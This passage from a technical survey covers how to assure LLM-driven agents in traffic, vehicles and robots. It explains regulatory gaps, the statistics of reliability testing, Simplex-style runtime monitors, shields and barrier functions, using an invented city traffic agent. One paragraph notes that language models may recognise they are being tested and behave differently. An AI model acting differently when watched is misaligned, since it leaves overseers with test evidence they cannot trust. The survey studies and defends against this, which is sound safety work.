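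| A robotaxi gives way at a junction | UN Regulation 185 | That the signals and a whole fleet work well together |

Under the AI Act, who built an agent affects both the city's duties and which authority supervises the system. If the city builds a high-risk traffic system with a general-purpose LLM, it takes on the duties of a provider, including those on data it can't inspect. If it buys a finished agent, the seller is the provider and the city has the lighter duties of a user. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors, while national authorities supervise most others. Two cities with identical agents could therefore have different supervisors if one bought from the LLM developer and the other from a local signal company.

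Annex III also lists, as a high-risk use, AI that sets priorities in dispatching emergency services. Clearing the way for an ambulance is not dispatching it, but the agent might come close to setting such priorities if two ambulances need the same junction and it decides which one waits.

The rules for the robotaxi depend on where it drives. In a European country that applies Regulation 185, the manufacturer needs approval before sale and must cover the language component in its safety case. In the United States, the manufacturer would certify the same car itself and obtain any required state permits. In both places the manufacturer may use UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 to organise its evidence, but a regulator would still have to decide whether that evidence is good enough for an LLM.

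The most serious gap is between the rules for vehicles and the rules for roads. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine crossing on red with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. The robotaxi's behaviour was at fault because it should have given way, but a signal system that had turned its light red could also have prevented the crash. If one authority examines the car and another examines the signals, each can find that its own part met the standard. In the invented city, somebody would have to be responsible for the hazard "an emergency vehicle meets conflicting traffic" across both vehicles and signals, and none of the regimes in the table assigns that responsibility.

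Some machines fit no existing category well. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups amended dozens of vehicle regulations but concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own category. In the EU, a delivery robot on the pavement may count as machinery, which is assessed as a product rather than as traffic. The traffic agent might therefore shorten a pedestrian phase to the nine-second minimum when the robot needs twelve seconds to cross. Both can comply with their own rules while the robot is still in the road when Ambulance 7 arrives.

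The regimes also leave a gap for changes made after approval. AUTOCRYPT notes that the new UN rules sit alongside existing ones on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, so a carmaker that replaces its language model has a process to follow. The robotaxi company's routing model may run in an office, outside that process. If the supplier replaces that model overnight, the company might start sending cars through Mill Street, and the city's agent would keep requesting timings that the city's engineers had tested against the old routes. To close that gap today, the city would have to require notice of model changes in its own agreement with the company.

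## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough

If nobody can trace a requirement through an LLM, the city might instead run the agent many times and count the dangerous failures. The number of runs needed is easy to calculate, but it is enormous for the failure rates that safety standards set for critical functions. The calculation also assumes conditions that LLM agents often don't meet.

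### The rule of three

Suppose the traffic agent has an unknown probability p of doing something dangerous in any one trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

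p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 dispatches without a dangerous error, the city could claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 dispatches. For 99% confidence, it would need about 4,600. The 95% means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that the agent is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

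The same reasoning works for failures per hour. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the hours of operation needed for each safety integrity level (SIL). The upper limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that limit, a system must run for 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. For 99% confidence, the failure-free run must last 4.6 × 10⁷ hours. A thousand identical agents running at once could accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours in about three and a half years, but a single dangerous failure would raise the 95% requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

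An agent that decides every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. A target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour therefore allows 10⁻⁷ ÷ 360 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, or one dangerous decision in 3.6 billion. To show that the agent meets this target, testers would need about 11 billion decisions without a dangerous failure.

If each decision takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies of the agent could make that many decisions in about four months. Checking them is harder. At one minute each, people would need 180 million hours, or roughly 100,000 working years. A program or a second model could do the checking, but one false alarm per million decisions would still leave about 11,000 alarms for people to investigate. The checker would also have to catch every real failure, because perfect failure detection is one of the conditions Ladkin lists for the calculation.

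### The classic arguments against relying on tests

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how much testing flight control software would need. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹, a system that processes ten inputs a second can fail on at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. At that rate, testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

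Developers normally fix the bugs they find, so software should improve during testing. Reliability growth models estimate the final failure rate from that improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if this trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

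The later bugs take so long to find because they rarely cause a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed bugs each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such bugs prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A long list of fixed bugs is therefore weak evidence that the remaining failure rate is low.

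*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice as well as testing. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of the most extreme levels of dependability. A record without failures predicts little about future failures. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after T hours without a failure the probability of another t hours without one is T/(T + t), so a year without failures gives only a 50% chance that the next year will also have none.

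*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. The study concluded that some safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate, and that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances. Test driving alone therefore could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

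Confidence in airliner software cannot rest on testing alone, because nobody has tested it for a million years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and the software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. Aviation engineers achieve this mainly with code reviews, static analysis and testing, which work because the engineers understand how the program operates. They lack that understanding of a large learned model, so they have to rely on methods such as random tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which Bloomfield and Rushby say provide "very low confidence". The limits of testing are therefore a bigger problem for an LLM than for an autopilot.

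### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three does not account for what an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief, called a prior, and update it with the test results. But when failures are rare, the answer can depend heavily on the exact prior, and few assessors could justify one in full detail.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor might only be 90% confident that a car's death rate is at or below the developers' goal ε, set at a hundredth of the human rate. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this belief. For n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with death rate p, are in simplified form

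odds after = odds before × e^(n(p − ε))

Raising an assessor's confidence from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) takes 69 million miles of testing, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles to reach 95%.

In the first case, the driving only about doubles the odds, and most of the final confidence was there at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that initial confidence on conventional safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them. An assessor has little reason to start at 90% for an LLM agent without such a backup.

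A death on record also raises the required mileage more under this method. With one death and 90% initial confidence, showing a death rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, it would take 1.15 billion miles, so a car could be approved too early.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation makes it easier to run more trials. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and over 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. A simulated mile is as strong evidence as a real one only if the simulator produces each situation as often as the road does and responds to the car as the road would. If the simulated dispatchers never type "same as last night but not over the bridge", testing will not show that the agent uses the bridge anyway. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest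 using failure-free simulation to strengthen the prior.

Testers can also concentrate on rare, dangerous situations and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose messages sent during storms make up one in 1,000 of the city's dispatches, and the testers make them half of a 10,000-message test. Each failure on a storm message then gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If the agent fails five times, always on storm messages, the estimated failure probability in normal use is

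(5 × 0.002) ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

Ordinary sampling would need about five million messages to produce five such failures. But the estimate also relies on the 5,000 ordinary messages, which the agent handled without error. By the rule of three, those results only show that the agent fails on fewer than six in 10,000 ordinary messages, a limit hundreds of times higher than the estimate. Importance sampling works well when engineers already know where the failures are. It also needs accurate message frequencies. If storm messages are really one in 100, the failures they cause are ten times as common as estimated.

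Poor records can undermine any of these methods. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason, but a coarse log may record both only as "failure". They show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even detailed logs can't show what would have happened if the monitor hadn't made the car brake, so analysts have to reconstruct it in a simulation that may be wrong.

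### Why agent runs strain the assumptions

The rule of three requires independent trials. Ladkin explains that software can often meet this condition if it returns to the same initial state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do. An LLM agent keeps its history in its prompt, so misunderstanding one street name at the start of a shift may cause errors for the rest of the shift.

Suppose the city records 2,000 correct decisions over 20 shifts. If the decisions were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15% per decision. If one early mistake can spoil a whole shift, the city effectively has 20 trials, and the limit is about 14% per shift. Restarting the agent after every dispatch would make the decisions closer to independent, but the agent could no longer interpret "same again for 9". According to Bensalem and colleagues, how to calculate reliable limits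 from dependent agent runs is an open problem.

The test inputs must also match real use, including how often each kind occurs. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 80% of the first kind would see about 84% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 62%. Similarly, an agent tested on dispatches from a quiet week could look far more reliable than it would be during a flood.

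Small changes in wording create variation within each kind of request. Zhao separates this from the mix of requests, and the two combine as

P(failure) = Σ P(d) × Σ K(x | d) × F(x)

Here d is a request, such as "clear the route to the General", and P(d) is how often it occurs. K(x | d) is how often dispatchers phrase it as x, and F(x) is the probability that the agent fails on that phrasing. The first sum runs over all requests and the second over all phrasings of each request. A test with one standard phrasing per request estimates F only for that phrasing. In a study that Zhao cites, changing only the format of a prompt shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. LLaMA-2-13B is a small model from 2023, and newer models may be less sensitive to format, but the city would have to measure this with its own dispatchers' messages.

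Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested, for instance because the scenario is artificial, and may then behave differently. The tests would then measure a different failure probability from the one in service, and running more of them would not correct the error. The city could make this less likely by replaying real dispatches in their original format, or by letting the agent process live messages without carrying out its commands. With live messages, however, the agent would see that the signals never change in response to its commands, which could reveal the test.

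### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks use far fewer trials than these targets require. The table applies the rule of three to recent tests described earlier. Its last column gives the highest failure probability that a perfect score would not have ruled out. This calculation assumes that the test cases were a random sample of real use, which they were not.

| Test | Task | Cases | Result | Limit after a perfect score |
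|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feakins and colleagues, driving | Turn a spoken command into a vehicle action | 30 for each of four models | All four changed lanes when asked to speed up | 10% |
| Rojas and colleagues, power grids | Repair limit violations after the grid loses a component | 39 | 17 repaired | 7.7% |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA*, robots | Carry out instructions safely as conditions change | 66 base scenarios | Layout and vision changes reduced safety more than rewording | 4.5% |

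These tests remain useful for finding faults. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. Most benchmarks resemble debug testing because their designers choose difficult cases. An agent's score therefore does not give its failure rate in service, and even a high score does not show that the rate is low.

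Bensalem and colleagues report that none of the 16 agents tested in AgentSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark for general software agents, scored above 60% for safety. The agents averaged 68.4% on content but only 30.4% on behaviour. Newer models may do much better. But even an agent that scored 99.9% would have failed one case in 1,000, while the ten-second traffic agent must make no more than one dangerous decision in 3.6 billion. The benchmark could not show that an agent meets that limit unless its designers also knew how often each case occurs in practice.

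Al-Refai and colleagues found no standardised way to evaluate the trustworthiness of agents for power systems, vehicles, robots and drones, so a score from a grid study cannot be compared with one from a robot study. Sabir and colleagues found no transport study that fully tested how an agent handles missing or conflicting data and traced the effect on the outcome. If a dispatcher in the invented city reported a blocked road that the detectors showed as clear, the existing studies would be little help in predicting what the agent would do.

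### What robotaxi mileage can show

Waymo reports 170 million driverless miles, which gives robotaxis far more real-world experience than any of these agents. Kalra and Paddock considered it impractical to drive that far before release, and Waymo drove much of its mileage while carrying passengers.

The record is still too short to judge the death rate. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving these cars, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09. Under the method of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the hundredfold goal would be about 98% sure, after the same record with no deaths, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who began with 10% confidence would be about 41% sure. The national human rate also includes rural roads and motorways,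 where a city robotaxi may seldom drive, so comparisons with it need care.

Serious-injury crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide stronger evidence. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had four. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Waymo's mileage can therefore support a claim like its reported reduction of more than ten-fold, provided that the human figures come from similar roads and count injuries in the same way. Deaths may not fall by the same factor, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed. Takeovers by safety drivers in test cars are more common still, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in takeovers.

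There is less evidence about Waymo's vision-language model than the total mileage suggests, because the model is meant for rare scenes. If a robotaxi met a burning vehicle once every million miles, the fleet would have had about 170 such encounters. Even if the model had handled all of them correctly, its failure probability could still be as high as 1.8% per encounter.

The record also covers only the software versions that produced it. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that replaces a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show human-level safety if the assessor began with 90% confidence in the design. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that an entirely new car would need at 90% initial confidence,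 because a belief that a version is probably no worse than the old one is weaker evidence than good reason to trust the version itself. Waymo can collect such miles with a large fleet, but a city with one traffic agent cannot gather comparable evidence each time its supplier changes the model.

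## Checking each action before it is carried out

Testing alone cannot show that the traffic agent is safe enough, and much of the test evidence no longer applies once the supplier changes the model. The city can instead build an action gate, a component outside the agent that approves or blocks each proposed action, and base its safety claim on the gate. The gate only has to recognise dangerous actions, which is often much easier than choosing good ones.

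Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, with this approach, the safety proof does not get harder as the planner becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the planner changes. They still want some confidence in the planner itself, because a gate that blocks every third request may protect pedestrians but won't get an ambulance to hospital.

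### The Simplex pattern

Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, combines an unproven planner with a simple monitor and a proven fallback controller. It repeats three steps:

1. The planner, which could be an LLM, proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over.

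Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between the controllers, but not the planner.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint now, from recoverable states, in which the fallback can keep them satisfied from then on. Suppose an automated shuttle carries standing passengers and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. A lorry has stopped ahead. The shuttle's state is admissible until it hits the lorry, but recoverable only while it can still stop in time:

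h = 2s − v² ≥ 0

Here s is the distance to the lorry in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same formula for a vehicle approaching an obstacle. At 9 metres per second the shuttle needs 40.5 metres to stop, so with 45 metres left it is recoverable, and h is 9.

Now the planner proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for one second. The shuttle would then be travelling at 10 metres per second with 35.5 metres left, but it would need 50 metres to stop. A collision would be inevitable, although nothing would yet be visibly wrong. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback before that second begins.

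A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that covers how far the state can change before the next check. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs a smaller margin than one that checks once a second, so it can leave the planner in control for longer. The monitor also can't wait for a slow LLM to finish its next answer. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle.

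Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, as in the formula, or have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre each time it checks an action. Hobbs and colleagues explain that regions calculated in advance are quick to check but often too cautious, and hard to calculate for complex machines. Simulation adapts better to changing surroundings but needs more computing power and an accurate forecast.

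*ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex, which uses runtime checks on controllers whose internals are unavailable, so it suits a rented LLM. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that some versions check a whole sequence of commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

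The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may switch back and forth between controllers and become unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time for the fallback controller to keep control.

F-16 fighter jets carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot in the planner's role. On a training flight in May 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

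*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use language models. The paper is a research agenda, not a trial. Al-Refai and colleagues find that agents for power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks still make little use of runtime monitoring.

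### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield applies rules to individual steps, such as tool calls. Du and Chan describe a "safety chip" for robots that translates a user's safety constraints into temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing, and blocks any action that would break them. In the invented city, a shield could keep a record that the agent is holding the light green on Harbour Road and block a request to close a lane on the bypass, because the two together could trap a second ambulance.

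Bensalem and colleagues cite encouraging results for such tools. AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of tests with code-writing agents and stopped every hazardous action in tests with embodied agents. ShieldAgent, which extracts its rules from policy documents, had a rule recall of 90.1%, so it missed roughly one relevant rule in ten and could not enforce the rules it missed.

Some shields also need a model of each action's effects. Engineers can write one for a set of traffic signals, but they can hardly write one for a household robot that accepts any request.

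A control barrier function suits continuous movement, because the filter built on it can adjust a command slightly without replacing it. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The shuttle may approach the edge of the safe region, but it has to do so more slowly as h gets smaller. At the edge itself, h may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal.

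For the shuttle, the distance s shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the acceleration. This gives dh/dt = −2v(1 + u), and the condition becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1

The table uses α = 0.5 and a speed of 8 metres per second.

| Distance to the lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 36 | 0.125 m/s² |
| 40 m | 16 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 32 m | 0 | −1 m/s² |

If the planner tells the shuttle to hold its speed with 40 metres left, the filter brakes at half strength instead. If the planner is already braking at 0.7 of full strength, the filter changes nothing. A Simplex monitor would let the shuttle continue until it had little more than 32 metres left, then brake at full strength. Hobbs and colleagues note that the smoother method generally needs more computing power.

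Both methods depend on the figure used for the shuttle's braking. If a wet road reduces braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 40 metres to stop from this speed, so the calculated limit of 32 metres is too short.

Barrier functions work on numbers, so they can filter the output of a vision-language-action model, which written rules about tool calls cannot check. But engineers can write a barrier function for the distance to a lorry much more easily than for whether a robot is holding a knife the wrong way round.

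### What a traffic-signal monitor can detect

The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet is similar to these designs. It switches the junction to flashing signals when conflicting greens light up. Because it detects them by comparing the lamp voltages with a table of conflicting flows, it responds the same way whether the cause is an LLM's request, a programming mistake or a loose wire.

This monitor acts once the conflict has begun, so the green lights may overlap for a moment. In the invented city, the cabinet also checks every requested plan against the same table before it takes effect. If the cabinet finds a conflict or a pedestrian phase under nine seconds, it rejects the plan and keeps the current timings.

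Neither check would catch a bad route. For example, a dispatcher might write "same as last night but not over the bridge", and the agent might clear the route over the bridge, where a lorry has broken down. The requests would pass both checks because each junction would have a legal set of greens and a long enough pedestrian phase, but the ambulance would get stuck.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this kind of gap. It notes that runtime filters mainly check whether a manoeuvre is feasible, avoids collisions and keeps the vehicle on the road. The framework checks whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable, meaning that the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the traffic agent, a similar gate could check that every street on the route is open and that the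 ambulance can arrive within eight minutes.

That gate would need live information about closures and a destination from a source other than the LLM. It would also reject some good routes when the closure information is out of date. The conflict table avoids these problems because the layout of a junction rarely changes.

### Three checks at different times

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single gate can cover intent, operating conditions and physical movement, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. They propose three layers, shown in the table for their care-home robot.

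| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The plan against the request, the rules and the user's permissions | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | After the sensors report, before the robot moves, and again during the task | The conditions against the ODD, and how much autonomy they allow | Blocks a visit to a room closed for a clinical procedure |
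| Functional | Continuously during movement | Distances, forces and speeds | Halts when a resident enters the corridor, and limits the arm's force |

Each layer has a contract stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For example, the user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the operational layer assumes this. Information also flows back. If moved furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18, the functional layer reports this, and the robot can get a new plan. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already combined contracts of this type with Simplex, a runtime assurance architecture.

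The probability that all three guarantees hold is a product:

P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p₂ is the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds when the user layer's does, and p₃ is the probability that the functional layer's guarantee holds when both of the others do. With the paper's illustrative values, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. It does not assume that the layers fail independently, but p₂ and p₃ must be measured on cases that passed the earlier layers.

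If engineers know only how often each layer's guarantee holds overall, they can still calculate a lower bound. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Here each p is a layer's overall figure, not conditioned on the earlier layers. The paper uses 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a bound of 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer's figure to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62. Raising the figures for both other layers to 0.99 brings the bound back only to 0.73.

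The paper also lists a "lower bound" of 0.830 alongside a value of 0.826 that it presents as exact, but a lower bound cannot exceed the exact value. The formula behind the 0.830 gives an upper bound. The 0.826 differs from the exact 0.857 above because the two calculations make different assumptions about how often the layers fail together. The product and the simple lower bound are both correct.

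Bensalem and colleagues chose these figures with results from separate benchmarks in mind, and none of them describes a real robot. Even 0.857 would mean about one unsafe run in seven. To guarantee at most one unsafe run in 1,000 with the simple bound, each layer could fail at most about once in 3,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing this for one layer with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 independent runs without a failure.

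### Whether three layers are necessary

The paper's title describes the architecture as "structurally required". The proof assumes three conditions: a system must approve the intent before it observes the world, judge the operating conditions from real observations, and check movement as it happens. Under these conditions, any design with fewer than three stages either breaks one of them or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

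The second possibility makes the claim hard to refute, because a single program that ran the three checks in turn would count as having three layers. The proof therefore supports checking at three different times, but not necessarily building three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make a component harder to audit and its failure rates harder to estimate. That is a good engineering reason to separate the layers, but it doesn't prove that no other design can work.

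The condition on intent is also stricter than their reason for it requires. They point out that physical actions are often irreversible, but this only means that approval must come before the first physical action. The traffic agent can read every detector on Harbour Road without changing a traffic light. One gate could therefore check the intent and the state of the streets together. Sometimes it would have to, because "use whichever bridge is open" doesn't identify a route until the agent knows which bridge is open.

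They also reject worst-case limits on movement as too conservative to be practical. That may be true for a robot among care-home residents, but the conflict table and the nine-second minimum are both worst-case limits, and both are practical. For some hazards, one well-placed check is enough. Their more basic point is still right, because a filter that reads only the dispatcher's message can't establish that the bridge is blocked.

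Bensalem and colleagues see training safety into the model itself as a complement to contracts. They leave open whether training could replace contracts, but think this unlikely where a system needs certification. They prefer a yes-or-no guarantee to a probability where one is achievable, but argue that the randomness of LLMs and the noise in sensors make such a guarantee impossible for the whole system.

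Another objection is that three checks in a row take time, so the proposal is limited to agents that plan slowly enough to wait for them, such as the traffic agent. The paper also concedes that the architecture does not address usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action could pass certification.

### A prototype for robots that work near people

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a safety check designed to meet Category 3 and Performance Level d of ISO 13849. Category 3 requires that a single fault not disable the safety function.

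The LLM works only at design time, when it helps turn the text of the standard into a rule that engineers then check. While the robot runs, two low-cost RK3588 computer boards each process camera images with a neural network that detects people. Ordinary code then stops the robot if someone is too close, slows it if they are near, and otherwise lets it run at full speed. The boards exchange regular "heartbeat" signals and monitor each other's voltages, so that one can keep working if the other fails.

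Huang and colleagues ran 10,000 detection cycles across three scenes: one worker in clear view, one worker partly hidden, and several workers together. The time from camera to safety decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. They report a worst-case time of 57.66 milliseconds, but this is only the longest they observed. By the rule of three, up to three cycles in 10,000 could take longer, which is about 30 an hour if each cycle starts when the last one ends. A timer triggers an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds its limit, so a late decision should interrupt production rather than cause an injury.

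They also introduced four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Frozen AI accelerator | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The threshold for sensor faults was deliberately set at two seconds to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres, and only the other board can detect them. Protection also depends on one board during each 40-second restart.

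The distance rule itself needs a closer look. It requires

d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

where d is the distance to the person, v is the highest speed at which person and robot can approach each other, T is the time to a safety decision, and b is the robot's braking distance. T leaves out the time the arm takes to brake. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second and stops in 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres, while someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. With T at 57.66 milliseconds, the rule accepts a distance of about 0.45 metres. But before the arm stopped, it and the person would together cover about 1 metre, so they could collide while the arm was still moving. An engineer reviewing an LLM's rule would have to notice the missing term.

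The paper also gives no figure for how often the detector misses a person, which matters more for a worker's safety than a few milliseconds. It does not estimate dangerous failures per hour either, so the trials do not show that the system reaches Performance Level d. Huang and colleagues describe a "practical implementation path" and do not claim full certification.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) explains that separating a planner from its monitor is not enough to achieve an integrity level. Engineers still have to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the machine safe. They also have to analyse any sensors, power supplies and processors that the planner and monitor share.

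### False alarms and unsafe stops

Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues compare the effects of false alarms in lifts and aircraft. If a lift's doors reopen for no reason, people can take the stairs, so designers accept false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. In a fighter jet, however, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission.

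The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

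A fixed rule such as the nine-second minimum causes few false alarms because the cabinet only compares two numbers. False alarms become a problem when a monitor has to estimate something. Suppose the city adds a camera to detect whether anyone is still on the crossing, and it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that decides every ten seconds makes 259,200 decisions in a 30-day month, which would produce about 259 false alarms. If the agent made one dangerous request that month, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

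Some newer designs let the safe and complex parts communicate, to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this from low-level control to perception. Every such connection needs its own analysis, because part of the reason to trust the gate is that it works independently of the planner.

The fallback can also be dangerous. A ground vehicle can often stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe area. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a crash. It also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed, which prevents a wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

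Switching the city's traffic signals to flashing prevents conflicting greens, but it also removes the pedestrian phase and may delay the ambulance. Stopping the shuttle is usually safe on Harbour Road, but on a railway level crossing it could leave the shuttle in front of a train. The monitor therefore should not always assume that a stopped shuttle is safe, and has to keep the shuttle off the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

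## Failures shared by the agent, its checker and connected systems

An action gate gives little protection if it tends to fail when the agent does. Suppose the invented city builds a gate that checks whether every street on an ambulance's route is open. The agent and the gate both read the roads department's list of closures. A crew closes the bridge and forgets to update the list. The agent routes Ambulance 7 over the bridge and the gate approves, although both are working as designed.

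This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. The reason can be wrong data, an ambiguous specification, a power supply or a language model that two products share. Agreement between the agent and the gate is evidence that the bridge is open only if at least one of them would probably have flagged the bridge if it were closed.

### How correlation cancels redundancy

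Suppose the agent and the gate are each wrong about a route on 1% of dispatches, and an ambulance gets stuck only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of dispatches, or one in 10,000.

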